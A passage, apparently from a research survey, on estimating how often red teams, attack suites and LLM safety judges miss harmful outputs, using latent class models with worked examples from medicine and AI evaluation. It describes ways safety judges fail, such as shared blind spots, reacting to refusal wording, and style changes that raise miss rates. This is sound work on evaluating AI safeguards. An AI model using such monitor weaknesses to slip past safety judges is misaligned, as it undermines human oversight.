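If the verdicts of the red team and the suite were unrelated, the suite would flag a quarter of the red team's 128 pairs, or 32. It actually flags about 103 of them. When the tests' errors are independent, the 71 extra agreements can have only one source, which is that both tests respond to whether a pair is vulnerable. The number of extra agreements is

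excess = *N* × π(1 − π) × J₁ × J₂

where *N* is the number of pairs, π is the share that are vulnerable, and J₁ and J₂ are the two tests' values of Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. J measures how much more often a test flags vulnerable pairs than safe ones.

| Two tests | Both flag | Expected if unrelated | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team and suite | 102.8 | 32.0 | 70.8 |
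| Red team and proxy | 90.4 | 24.3 | 66.1 |
| Suite and proxy | 131.5 | 47.5 | 84.0 |

The red team's J appears in both of the first two rows, so dividing 70.8 by 66.1 cancels it and shows that the suite's J is 1.07 times the proxy's. The same division with the other rows gives the red team's J relative to the other two. The number of pairs that all three tests flag then determines the prevalence, and the error rates follow. Two tests give only one excess, so no ratio can be calculated.

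### The model

The model assumes that every pair belongs to one of two classes, vulnerable or safe. A pattern *y* is one combination of results, such as "the red team passes the pair, and the suite and the proxy flag it". *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* gives the probability of a pattern in a form equivalent to

P(*y*) = π × A(*y*) + (1 − π) × B(*y*)

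- π is the prevalence, the share of pairs that are vulnerable.
- A(*y*) is the probability of the pattern for a vulnerable pair. It is a product with one factor for each test: the test's sensitivity if it flags the pair, and 1 − sensitivity if it passes it.
- B(*y*) is the probability of the pattern for a safe pair. Here the factor is 1 − specificity if the test flags the pair, and specificity if it passes it.

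Multiplying the factors within each class is correct only if the tests' errors are independent. For the pattern above,

P(*y*) = 0.20 × (0.40 × 0.85 × 0.75) + 0.80 × (0.99 × 0.10 × 0.05) = 0.0510 + 0.0040 = 0.0550

so about 55 of the 1,000 pairs should show it.

The likelihood of the whole data set is the product of P(*y*) over all pairs. Fitting the model means finding the prevalence and error rates that maximize this product.

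### How many tests are enough

Two tests sort pairs into four cells, but the total is fixed, so only three counts are free to vary. The model has five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the prevalence. Many sets of values therefore fit the same table perfectly.

A real table shows how different those sets can be. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), which presents a method of training models to resist attacks, had two judges label the trained model's responses to 400 harmful requests. Llama Guard and a judge based on a DeepSeek model both called 36 responses unsafe and 325 safe. Llama Guard alone flagged 26 and the DeepSeek judge alone flagged 13. Here are three explanations that reproduce all four numbers exactly:

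| Assumption | Unsafe responses | Llama Guard: sensitivity, specificity | DeepSeek judge: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard is always right | 15.5% | 100%, 100% | 58%, 96% |
| The DeepSeek judge is always right | 12.3% | 73%, 93% | 100%, 100% |
| Neither raises false alarms, and their misses are independent | 21.1% | 73%, 100% | 58%, 100% |

The judges agree on 90% of the responses, yet the third explanation implies nearly twice as many unsafe responses as the second. Labelling more responses with the same two judges wouldn't help to choose between these explanations.

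With a third test, there are seven free counts and seven unknowns. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) gives the general rule. If *R* tests cover *S* populations and each test has the same error rates in every population, there are (2^*R* − 1) × *S* free counts and 2*R* + *S* unknowns.

| Tests | Populations | Free counts | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
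| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| 5 | 1 | 31 | 11 |

A unique solution requires at least as many free counts as unknowns, but having enough counts does not guarantee one. A test that flags vulnerable and safe pairs equally often adds counts but no information. Even with good tests, every solution has a mirror image that swaps the two classes and fits the data equally well. For example, a prevalence of 20% becomes 80%, and each test's sensitivity becomes 1 − its specificity. Analysts rule out the mirror image by assuming that the tests are better than chance.

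Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, found a less obvious failure when a language model labels each item several times and its answers about the same item have an unknown correlation. They prove that with four answers per item, two different sets of error rates fit equally well over a whole range of true values, even though there are four free counts for four unknowns. Five answers are enough to determine the error rates in almost every case.

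### Fitting the model to three tests

The usual fitting method is expectation-maximisation (EM), which needs a starting guess and then alternates between guessing each pair's state and re-estimating the error rates. Suppose the developer first assumes that half of the pairs are vulnerable and that every test has 80% sensitivity and specificity. Each flag then multiplies the odds that a pair is vulnerable by four, and each pass divides them by four, which gives the probabilities in the fifth column below.

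| Red team | Suite | Proxy | Pairs | Probability, first guess | Probability, final | Truly vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 76.5 | 0.985 | over 0.99 | 76.5 |
| + | + | − | 26.3 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 25.5 |
| + | − | + | 13.9 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 13.5 |
| + | − | − | 11.3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 4.5 |
| − | + | + | 55.0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 51.0 |
| − | + | − | 92.2 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 17.0 |
| − | − | + | 44.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 9.0 |
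| − | − | − | 680.2 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 3.0 |

1. **Expectation.** Multiply each count by its probability. The total is 191.5 vulnerable pairs, of which the red team flagged 109.7, the suite 158.8 and the proxy 139.3.
2. **Maximisation.** Treat those figures as if they were real counts. The prevalence is 191.5 out of 1,000, or 19%. The sensitivities are 57% for the red team, 83% for the suite and 73% for the proxy, and the specificities are 98%, 89% and 94%.

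One round has already brought a poor guess close to the true values. The new error rates give new probabilities, and the cycle repeats until the estimates stop changing. For pairs that the suite and the proxy flag but the red team doesn't, the probability starts at 0.80, rises to 0.90 after one round and settles at 0.93.

Those 55 pairs are the most useful product of the analysis. When the red team serves as the reference, all of them count as false alarms by the suite and the proxy. By the model's estimate, about 51 of them are real vulnerabilities, out of the 80 that the red team missed. A random 55 of the pairs that the red team passed would include only about five vulnerable ones, so these 55 are better ones for experts to search again.

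By contrast, the 11 pairs that only the red team flags are more likely to be safe than vulnerable under the model. Red teaming has a false-alarm rate of only 1%, but passes on the other two tests outweigh its single flag. The team can settle these cases by reading the transcripts.

The table uses exact expected counts. Real counts would vary by chance, and so would the estimates. The model also has seven unknowns and only seven free counts, so no counts are left over to test its assumptions.

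### Two tests in two populations

Hui and Walter are best known for a design that needs only two tests. The developer applies both tests to two populations with different prevalences and assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations. The second population adds three free counts but only one unknown, its prevalence.

Suppose the 1,000 pairs fall into two harm categories of 500 each, with 40 vulnerable pairs in category A and 160 in category B. The red team and the proxy would give these results:

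| Result | Category A (8% vulnerable) | Category B (32% vulnerable) |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag the pair | 18.2 | 72.2 |
| Only the proxy flags it | 34.8 | 64.8 |
| Only the red team flags it | 10.4 | 27.2 |
| Neither flags it | 436.6 | 335.8 |

Between A and B, the share of pairs flagged by the red team rises from 5.7% to 19.9%, the share flagged by the proxy from 10.6% to 27.4%, and the share flagged by both from 3.6% to 14.4%. If A and B differ only in the prevalence of vulnerable pairs, all three shares change linearly with prevalence, and the developer can extend the lines in both directions. If all pairs were safe, or all were vulnerable, the two tests would be independent, so the share flagged by both would equal the product of their separate shares. This holds at only two points on the lines. At the point where all pairs are safe, the red team flags 1% and the proxy 5%, which are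 their false-alarm rates. At the point where all pairs are vulnerable, they flag 60% and 75%, which are their sensitivities.

The method fails if the prevalences are equal, because there is then no line to extend, and it is unreliable if they are close. With prevalences of 18% and 22%, the red team's share would differ between the categories by only 2.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1 points.

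Hui and Walter tried the design on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. One population was 555 people from a school district in the southern United States, with an estimated prevalence of 2.7%. The other was 1,322 people from a Missouri sanatorium, with an estimated prevalence of 71.7%. The Mantoux test missed an estimated 3.4% of infections and the Tine test 3.1%, with standard errors of about 0.7 and 0.6 percentage points. The sanatorium study also reported results for 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis, of whom the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%.

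That is good agreement, but the 362 patients may be among the 1,322, and the comparison covers only the misses, not the false alarms. Hui and Walter themselves also think independence is reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both tests in this example look for a skin reaction on the arm.

They also tried a simpler method, treating the Mantoux test as perfect and estimating the Tine test's false alarm rate in the school district and its miss rate in the sanatorium. This gave 1.7% and 3.4%, close to the latent class model's 1.6% and 3.1%. The model adds little when one population is nearly all healthy and the other mostly ill. A safety team could similarly get a rough estimate of a judge's specificity by running it on answers to plainly harmless requests.

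### Many raters and more than two labels

Dawid and Skene published a general version of the method in 1979, for any number of raters and labels. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table showing how often the rater gives each label to items with each true label. With two labels, the method has to estimate only a sensitivity and a specificity for each rater, but a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5 requires 20 numbers per rater and therefore far more data.

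*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) traces a line of crowdsourcing models back to Dawid and Skene. Later versions allow some items to be harder than others, and a recent one, CARE, accounts for the biases that language-model judges share.

The method can be better than a majority vote because it estimates how accurate each test is and weights its results accordingly. In the running example the two happen to agree, since every pair with a probability above one half has at least two flags. But if people read the red team's apparent successes and discard the false ones, any remaining red-team flag proves that the pair is vulnerable, even if the other two tests pass it.

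*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses the Dawid-Skene model to find individual verdicts that language-model judges may have got wrong. It scores each item by the entropy of its estimated probability, which is highest when the probability is one half and zero when it is 0 or 1. Of the two mirror-image solutions, it chooses the one that agrees better with the majority vote. In the running example, the 11 pairs that only the red team flags have the highest entropy, so people should read those first.

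### Adding what is already known

A Bayesian version of the model can use information from outside the data. The analyst expresses what is known about each error rate as a prior, a distribution over its possible values, then uses the data to update all the priors together. Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal (1995), in *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests*, used this approach with two tests and one population, where the counts alone can't determine the prevalence and error rates.

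Joseph and colleagues studied infection with *Strongyloides*, a parasitic worm, in 162 Cambodian refugees who had arrived in Montreal. Stool examination under a microscope was positive in 24.7% of the refugees, and a blood test for antibodies was positive in 77.2%. A panel of experts gave a plausible range for each error rate, and the researchers turned these ranges into beta distributions. A beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* carries as much information as an earlier sample of *a* + *b* cases in which the test was right *a* times.

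| | Prior median (95% range) | After the data |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 50% (3% to 98%) | 76% (52% to 91%) |
| Stool examination, sensitivity | 24% (7% to 47%) | 31% (22% to 44%) |
| Stool examination, specificity | 95% (89% to 99%) | 96% (91% to 99%) |
| Blood test, sensitivity | 81% (63% to 92%) | 89% (80% to 95%) |
| Blood test, specificity | 72% (31% to 96%) | 67% (36% to 95%) |

They fitted the model with a Gibbs sampler, which is closely related to EM but draws random values instead of calculating averages. It draws the number of truly infected patients in each cell, given the current error rates, then draws new error rates given those numbers, and repeats this many times. The draws show the range of values compatible with both the data and the priors.

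The prevalence estimate improved greatly, but the estimate of the blood test's specificity barely changed. Only about 39 of the patients were uninfected, so the data added little to the experts' opinion. More generally, when a model has more unknowns than free counts, no amount of data can fully replace the prior. A developer should therefore print the priors next to the results, as in the table above, so that readers can see which estimates came from the data.

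The stool examination resembles a red team. It is positive only when someone sees the parasite, so false positives are rare, but it misses most infections. Beltrame, Guerriero and colleagues (2017), in *Accuracy of parasitological and immunological tests for the screening of human schistosomiasis*, describe the same pattern for another worm. Microscopy has a specificity of virtually 100% but a sensitivity of only 40% to 60%. They tested 373 patients, most of them African asylum seekers in Italy. Only 34% of the positive results from a rapid blood test counted as correct when microscopy was the reference. A latent class model raised that estimate to 72%. The model assumed that the tests' errors were independent, but three of the five tests look for antibodies in blood and may share errors, so 72% may be too high.

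A red team whose successes people have verified deserves a similar prior. The developer might give its specificity a beta distribution with parameters 199 and 1, which is worth 200 safe pairs with one false alarm. In the running example, the effect is easiest to see if verification is perfect. The red team then has 120 real successes, and the proxy flags 90 of them. Since the errors are independent, the proxy's sensitivity must be 90 out of 120, or 75%, and no other assumption is needed. The prevalence and the red team's own sensitivity still depend on the proxy's specificity:

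| Proxy's specificity | Vulnerable pairs | Red team's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 176 | 68% |
| 95% (true) | 200 | 60% |
| 97% | 222 | 54% |

If the developer could establish that the proxy's specificity is between 93% and 97%, perhaps by running it on pairs that are almost certainly safe, two tests in one population would give a useful estimate of how much the red team misses. If the suite is added as a third test and verification is perfect, there are six unknowns and seven free counts, which leaves one count for checking the model.

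A few human labels can also anchor the latent class model. Zhang and Martinez tried this with language models that judged whether an answer matched a reference answer. Where the judges could barely tell right from wrong, with a J of about 0.16, labelling 5% of the items cut the average error in the estimated prevalence from 29 percentage points to 3. The gain would be smaller in practice, because the researchers chose the labelled items to match the true proportions of right and wrong answers, which a real user wouldn't know. The labels didn't help classify the other items, because a weak judge's answers contain little information about each item and labels on different items don't add any.

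### Five tests for *Campylobacter*

*Campylobacter* is a common cause of bacterial gut infection. The usual reference is a stool culture, but the bacteria are fragile and may die before they grow in the laboratory. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* (Asselineau, Paye and colleagues, 2018) compared culture with four newer tests on samples from 623 patients at hospitals in Bordeaux and Lyon. One was PCR, and the other three were immunological tests, which use antibodies to detect molecules from the bacteria.

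Five tests give 31 free counts for 11 unknowns, so the researchers could use a more realistic model. They fitted three versions. The first assumed independent errors, the second allowed correlated errors among all five tests, and the third allowed them only among the three immunological tests, because those all detect the same kind of molecule. The third version needs just one more unknown than the first, the strength of the correlation. It fitted best, and the researchers prefer its estimates.

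| | Culture treated as perfect | Latent class model |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 9.0% | 10.5% (8.4% to 13.3%) |
| Culture, sensitivity | 100% by assumption | 82.1% (70.2% to 90.1%) |
| Ridascreen, sensitivity and specificity | Both lower | 98.5%, 97.9% |
| Premier Campy, sensitivity and specificity | Both lower | 97.2%, 99.1% |

Ridascreen and Premier Campy are two of the immunological tests. Treating culture as a perfect reference also understated the share of the newer tests' positive results that were correct, by 12% to 18%.

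The estimates make biological sense. They match the general expectation that culture would miss some infections and raise almost no false alarms, even though that expectation was not built into the model. The estimates also changed little when the researchers left out each immunological test in turn, although the confidence intervals widened.

The 623 patients provide less evidence than their number implies, because the five tests disagreed about only 60 of them. All five were negative for 522 patients and positive for 41. Of the 32 possible patterns of results, 15 never occurred. Fitting methods of this kind can also settle on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so Asselineau and colleagues started from 100 different sets of initial values to guard against this. A red-team data set in which most pairs are safe and most vulnerabilities are obvious would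 have the same problems.

### Tests that fail for different reasons

When an AI developer uses three language models to judge the same transcript, the judges resemble the three immunological tests for the same antigen. They share errors, and a latent class model that assumes their errors are independent will overestimate their accuracy.

Repeating one judge is worse, because a judge that misreads a response usually misreads it again. Zhang and Martinez collected ten answers per item from each of seven open models. On the half of their benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten answers contained as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. They estimated that no number of repeats would have provided more information than two independent answers.

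A developer might test single responses with different kinds of evidence by combining a language-model judge, a human expert and a practical check, such as running the code the model wrote. For model-behaviour pairs, the red team, the suite and the proxy should have separate prompts and separate judges. Reports of misuse after release could serve as a further test. They would miss many cases, mostly because nobody had tried the behaviour or reported it, but those reasons have little to do with why a red team fails.

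The tests also need to measure the same thing. If the proxy measures whether a single attempt succeeds and the red team measures whether any of fifty attempts does, the model's two latent classes may not correspond to either outcome.

### What can serve as two populations

Models resist some kinds of request far better than others, so harm categories can provide the difference in prevalence that the Hui-Walter design needs. But the method also assumes that a test's error rates are the same in both populations, and they often vary by category. Most of the harmful responses that the HarmBench classifier missed in the comparison by Wan and colleagues were misinformation, so using misinformation and weapons as the two populations would violate that assumption for this classifier.

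In the two-category example, suppose the proxy catches 55% of the vulnerable pairs in category A and 80% in category B, so that its overall sensitivity is still 75%. Hui and Walter's formulas now give a sensitivity of 86%, higher than the true figure in either category, and their estimate of category A's prevalence falls from 8% to 5%. The solution fits the counts perfectly, so the mistake can't be detected from the output.

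Model families have the same weakness, since Ameur and colleagues warn against borrowing a judge's error rates from another model. Two versions of the same model may be a better choice if an update changed how often the model complies but not how it writes. The developer would have to check this, for example by having people label some responses from each version.

A third population would help, since two tests in three populations give nine free counts for seven unknowns. With enough tests, the developer can also let the error rates differ between populations and check whether they do. Asselineau and colleagues added the hospital to their model and found no significant difference in the tests' accuracy between Bordeaux and Lyon.

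### Uses in machine learning

*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (Slote and Lee, 2024) applies the Hui-Walter design to machine learning. Two classifiers replace the medical tests, and the method updates their estimated error rates as new unlabelled data arrive. Slote and Lee suggest using natural groups, such as different data centres, as the populations. If there are none, they divide the data in two with a statistical clustering method. Clustering is risky because the clusters may differ in how hard their cases are as well as in prevalence, and the classifiers' error rates would then differ between clusters too. Slote and Lee demonstrated the method on two standard data sets, one of breast tumours and one of census records, by training classifiers on different columns of the same table.

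*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) uses a Bayesian model to assess judges of factual answers. The model estimates the probability that each answer is correct and the sensitivity and specificity of each judge, while allowing for mistakes and differences of opinion among human annotators. This allowance is sensible even for factual questions, since two annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.88 on one set of answers but only 0.75 on answers to ambiguous questions.

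In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) asked when imperfect judges can rank models correctly without any human labels. They represent each judge and each model as points in a simplex, which is a line when there are two labels. A judge's error rates mark two points on the line, and every model the judge scores lies between them, at a position set by the true share of its outputs that have each label. If the judge is better than chance and has the same error rates on every model, the order along the line is the true order, so the models can be ranked without knowing those error rates.

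With three or more labels, this no longer works. The line becomes a triangle or a higher-dimensional figure, and moving its corners can change the order of the models. Vossler and colleagues prove that some rankings remain undetermined even with unlimited data and judges that treat every model alike. A developer who wants a ranking without human labels therefore has a reason to prefer a "harmful or not" label to a five-point scale.

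Their Bayesian method tests how much a ranking depends on the assumption that judges treat models alike. It starts with that assumption and relaxes it step by step. On three of five benchmarks, the ranking hardly changed, with a correlation above 0.95 between the first and later versions. On the other two, MMLU Pro and Omni-MATH, the correlation fell to 0.77 and 0.86. The method's 95% intervals were also better calibrated. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they contained a model's true rank 89% of the time, compared with 56% for intervals that ignored the judges' errors. None of the five benchmarks measures safety.

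As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a latent class model to red-team results. The closest work is probably Kaur's, which recommends estimating a red team's sensitivity with positive controls. One obstacle is that most teams publish overall attack success rates, which don't record the cases on which different tests agreed. Another is that few teams apply tests of different kinds. Of the 76 red-teaming studies that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only three used human annotators to decide what was harmful, and only one of those combined them with a judge model.

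## Checking whether a latent class estimate can be believed

A latent class model returns a prevalence and a set of error rates whether or not its assumptions hold. With three tests, the basic model has as many unknowns as free counts, so a wrong version can fit the data perfectly. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, point out that results from three tests can't show whether the tests' errors are independent, and they caution strongly against using the method with so few. A developer who uses it anyway needs evidence from outside the model. Even with more tests, the estimates can be wrong for several reasons.

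### When tests miss the same cases

Suppose that, in the running example with three tests, the proxy shares the red team's weaknesses and catches 110 of the 120 vulnerable pairs that the red team found but only 40 of the 80 that it missed. The attack suite's errors are still independent of both. A latent class model that assumes independence throughout then gives these estimates:

| Test | Sensitivity: true, estimated | Specificity: true, estimated |
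|---|---|---|
| Red team | 60%, 74% | 99%, 99.5% |
| Proxy | 75%, 92% | 95%, 95.6% |
| Suite | 85%, 82% | 90%, 86.5% |

Assuming independence means attributing the extra agreement between the red team and the proxy to both being accurate, so their estimated accuracy rises. The suite, the only test without shared errors, looks less accurate than it is because it often disagrees with the other two. The estimated number of vulnerable pairs falls from 200 to 167. These estimates reproduce all eight pattern counts exactly, so the output doesn't reveal the mistake.

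Shared errors are common. Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025) write that conditional independence is rarely thought to be clinically valid. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports how accurate each of four safety judges was on the responses that the other three all got wrong. One judge was right 54% of the time overall but only 17% of the time on those responses. The accuracy of two others fell from 59% to 30% and from 51% to 23%. When exactly one of the other three judges was right, the remaining judge's accuracy was between 34% and 45%.

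Part of this fall may instead come from pooling harmful and harmless responses in the test. Suppose four judges flag most responses, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 28%, and make independent errors. Each is right 54% of the time on a balanced set. But the responses that three of them get wrong are nearly all harmless, so the fourth judge is right on only 29% of them. A developer should therefore run the held-out test separately on harmful and harmless responses. If the errors are independent, a judge's accuracy within each group won't depend on how the other judges did.

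*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) gives figures that allow this stricter comparison. Three older language models labelled 1,000 responses as toxic or not, and experts had already established that 650 were toxic. All three models missed the same 14.2% of the toxic responses, compared with the 4.5% that independent errors would produce. All three also flagged the same 4.3% of the 350 non-toxic responses, or about 15, when independent errors would produce about one.

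The table shows the results of fitting the independence model to the three judges' verdicts without using the expert labels. We calculated the last column from the published share of responses with each pattern of verdicts.

| | Expert labels | Latent class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic responses | 65% | 51% |
| GPT-4: sensitivity, specificity | 80%, 87% | 97%, 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo: sensitivity, specificity | 66%, 85% | 87%, 92% |
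| Claude-2: sensitivity, specificity | 35%, 86% | 43%, 89% |

When all three judges miss a toxic response, the fitted model usually classifies it as harmless. The model therefore estimates that GPT-4 missed 3% of toxic responses, when GPT-4 actually missed about 20%.

### When the inferred class is not harm

A latent class model finds whichever two groups best explain the verdicts, and the developer calls one of them "harmful". Suppose three judges mostly react to refusal wording. Of 1,000 responses, 700 contain such wording and 300 do not. Each judge flags 3% of the 700 and 95% of the 300, independently of the other judges. In fact, 150 of the 300 are harmful, and the rest are vague or off topic. Another 20 harmful responses are among the 700, because the target model apologised and then helped anyway.

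| | True value | Latent class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 17% | 30% |
| Each judge's sensitivity | 84% | 95% |
| Each judge's false-alarm rate | 20% | 3% |

The estimates are correct for detecting missing refusal wording. Adding more judges of the same kind would not expose the problem, because their errors are independent within the two groups and the model would still fit.

Uebersax showed in 1988 that this kind of mismatch tends to make tests look better than they are. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, sets out the argument, which has two conditions:

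- Each test flags cases in the inferred positive class at least as often as cases in the inferred negative class.
- Among cases in the same inferred class, the true state makes no difference to the tests' verdicts.

The truly harmless responses are split between the two inferred classes. Under the second condition, a judge's true false-alarm rate is therefore the average of its flag rates in the two classes, weighted by the number of harmless responses in each. In the example, this is (680 × 3% + 150 × 95%) / 830, or about 20%. The model's estimate is the flag rate in the negative class alone, which is 3% and, by the first condition, the lower of the two rates. An average can't be lower than the smallest number in it, so the estimate is either right or too low. The same reasoning applies to misses, where the estimate is 5% and the true rate is about 16%.

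Pepe and Janes analysed three hearing tests on 666 people whose true status was known from a gold standard, so they could compare the latent class estimates with the actual error rates.

| Hearing test | False alarms: true, estimated | Misses: true, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40%, 13% | 34%, 16% |
| 2 | 36%, 13% | 38%, 24% |
| 3 | 54%, 31% | 25%, 10% |

All six estimates are too low, most by at least half. The model also estimated the prevalence of impaired hearing at 54%, when it was 42%. It estimated a 99% chance of impairment for the 207 people who were positive on all three tests, but only 63% of them were impaired. For the 162 who were negative on all three, it estimated a 1% chance, but 23% were impaired.

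The tests' errors were not independent. Of the 389 people with normal hearing, 76 tested positive on all three tests, compared with about 30 expected if the errors had been independent. A developer who saw three judges agree on a response might be just as overconfident in their verdict.

Spencer gives another example from a survey that asked 954 university graduates about bad grades in three ways. According to the registrar's records, the questions missed 26%, 59% and 25% of the graduates who had received a D or an F. The model estimated these miss rates at 2%, 45% and 1%. Someone who has forgotten a bad grade, or prefers not to mention it, will probably deny it each time, and the model then places that person among the graduates with good grades.

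The result doesn't always hold, because the second condition can fail if something else affects the verdicts and is also related to the truth. Spencer constructs a case in which one background variable completely determines the verdicts, and the model estimates a false-alarm rate near 100% when the true rate is about 50%. With safety judges, response length could violate the condition if longer responses were both more likely to be harmful and more likely to be flagged within the same inferred class.

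Uebersax's argument also concerns only the gap between the inferred class and the true state. Small samples and other wrong assumptions add further errors, in either direction. Spencer cites an analysis of judges' and juries' verdicts in 411 criminal trials that estimated the judges' rate of wrongful conviction at zero, with a standard error of 40 percentage points.

People can find out what the classes represent by reading a random sample from each. In the refusal example, they would find that half of the responses in the supposedly harmful class are harmless. A developer can also take responses already known to be harmful or harmless, rewrite them in a different style, and run the judges again. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changes in features such as output style could raise a safety judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same data set.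 If several judges change their verdicts together when only the style changes, the latent class probably reflects style too.

### Models that fit equally well and disagree

Statisticians often relax the independence assumption with a random-effects model, which gives each case a hidden score for how easy it is to flag. For a case with true state *d* and score *R*, the chance that test *k* flags it is

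Φ(*a* + σ*R*)

Here *a* depends on the test and the true state, and σ is the strength of the shared effect. *R* follows a standard normal distribution across cases, and Φ converts the sum into a probability. The tests are independent once we fix both the true state and *R*, but when *R* varies they tend to make errors on the same cases, because a difficult case is difficult for all of them.

For example, suppose two judges each catch 90% of harmful responses of average difficulty, and σ is 1. Each catches only 61% of responses that are one standard deviation harder, and 99% of those one standard deviation easier. Over all harmful responses, each judge has a sensitivity of 82%, and 7.6% of the responses are missed by both judges, compared with 3.3% if their errors were independent.

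The developer also has to decide which tests share the effect. Asselineau and colleagues used the Akaike information criterion (AIC) to compare three possibilities for their five *Campylobacter* tests. The AIC falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra unknown, so a lower value is better.

| Tests with shared errors | Predicted negative on all five (observed 522) | Predicted positive on all five (observed 41) | AIC above the best |
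|---|---|---|---|
| None | 519.6 | 34.2 | 29.6 |
| All five | 521.2 | 42.4 | 12.0 |
| Only the three immunological tests | 522.1 | 40.2 | 0 |

Overall tests of fit rejected the first two models and narrowly failed to reject the third. Checks on pairs of tests still found unexplained dependence in two pairs. Asselineau and colleagues prefer the third model partly because its structure makes biological sense.

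Testing a model's fit is hard when most cases produce unanimous results and many patterns are rare. In simulations based on the *Campylobacter* data, standard tests that should reject a correct model 5% of the time rejected it between 0.2% and 11.6% of the time. Asselineau and colleagues therefore simulated 500 data sets from each fitted model and checked whether the real data fitted worse than the simulated ones. Red-team data are likely to need the same simulation-based check.

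A latent class model can fit the data well and still be wrong. Pepe and Janes report that Albert and Dodd (2004) found it usually impossible to tell one form of dependence between tests from another. When Albert and Dodd fitted different forms to the same data, the estimates of the tests' accuracy varied widely. Asselineau and colleagues cite Albert and Dodd's advice to use at least ten tests to distinguish the forms, which is more than most safety teams could run.

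The running example shows why good fit is weak evidence. One explanation of the counts has 200 vulnerable pairs and shared errors, and the other has 167 and independent errors. Both predict the same eight counts, so no number of additional pairs would distinguish them. Additional tests can help because they create new patterns of results on which the explanations may differ, but those patterns are often rare.

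Allowing for shared errors doesn't guarantee that the classes mean what the developer wants, either. Spencer shows that Uebersax's result extends to random-effects models under similar conditions. A developer should choose a few plausible structures in advance, based on which tests share prompts, judges or training data, and publish the estimates from all of them. If the red team's sensitivity is 60% under one structure and 74% under another that fits about as well, the developer's uncertainty about it spans at least 14 points.

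### When judges are close to chance

A latent class model relies on agreement beyond chance, and weak tests produce little of it. With 1,000 responses, 20% of them harmful, two judges with independent errors and a Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) of 0.7 both flag about 78 more responses than expected by chance. With a J of 0.1, the excess is only 1.6. If each judge flags about a quarter of the responses, luck alone moves the number of joint flags by about six, enough to hide an excess of 1.6.

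Zhang and Martinez measured the effect on language models that judged whether an answer was correct. They fitted a latent class model without human labels in 42 settings (seven judges, three sets of instructions and two sets of answers), then compared the results with human labels. An AUC of 0.5 means the model ranked the answers no better than chance.

| Judge's J | Settings | AUC | Average error in prevalence |
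|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 14 | 0.48 | 34 points |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 0.70 | 12 points |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13 | 0.85 | 5 points |
| Above 0.8 | 10 | 0.96 | 3 points |

Some safety judges fall in the top row. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, J is twice the accuracy minus 1. The average accuracy of 57% in *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore gives a J of 0.14, and the HarmBench classifier's 45% accuracy on Llama's answers to plain requests gives −0.10. Those responses were unusually hard to classify because another judge had already flagged them all, but they are the ones a developer most needs to classify.

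A negative J means that a judge flags harmless responses more often than harmful ones. If only one of three judges does this, its flags will match the other two judges' less often than chance predicts, which the developer can see in the counts. If all three do it, their flags will match more often than chance predicts, as they would for good judges, and a developer who assumes that the judges are better than chance will pick the wrong one of the two mirror-image solutions. In a simulation by Zhang and Martinez with a J of −0.30 and a true prevalence of 30%, the estimated prevalence averaged about 60%. The seven real settings with a J of zero or less were also the seven in which the model ranked answers worse than chance.

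Zhang and Martinez recommend estimating J from a small labelled sample before relying on an unlabelled analysis. With 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, the standard error of J is at most 0.1, which is small enough to distinguish a good judge from a useless one but not a J of 0.1 from one of 0.2.

### Repeated verdicts from one judge

When one judge labels the same response ten times, a standard latent class model assumes that the verdicts are independent given the response's true state. But a judge that repeats its mistakes mostly flags a response either zero or ten times. Independent verdicts would rarely be so unanimous unless the judge almost never made a mistake, so the fitted error rates fall towards zero.

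In Zhang and Martinez's data, the standard model underestimated the judge's total error rate (false alarms plus misses) in all 42 settings, by a median of 31 percentage points. None of its 95% intervals for the false-alarm rate contained the value calculated from human labels.

The proposed beta-binomial model lets each item have its own chance of being flagged. These chances follow one beta distribution for each true state, and a single extra parameter measures how strongly verdicts on the same item are correlated. On the balanced half of the benchmark, about 90% of the new model's 95% intervals for the false-alarm rate contained the true value. The intervals were about twelve times as wide as the standard model's, which gives some idea of how much the standard model had understated the uncertainty.

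The beta-binomial model removes only part of the bias when verdicts are highly correlated. In simulations with a true total error rate of 25%, ten verdicts per item and a correlation of 0.9, the model still underestimated that rate by about 19 percentage points. At a correlation of 0.5, it underestimated the rate by less than two points. The correlations on the balanced half ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so a correlation of 0.9 is realistic.

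### Bounds that don't need independence

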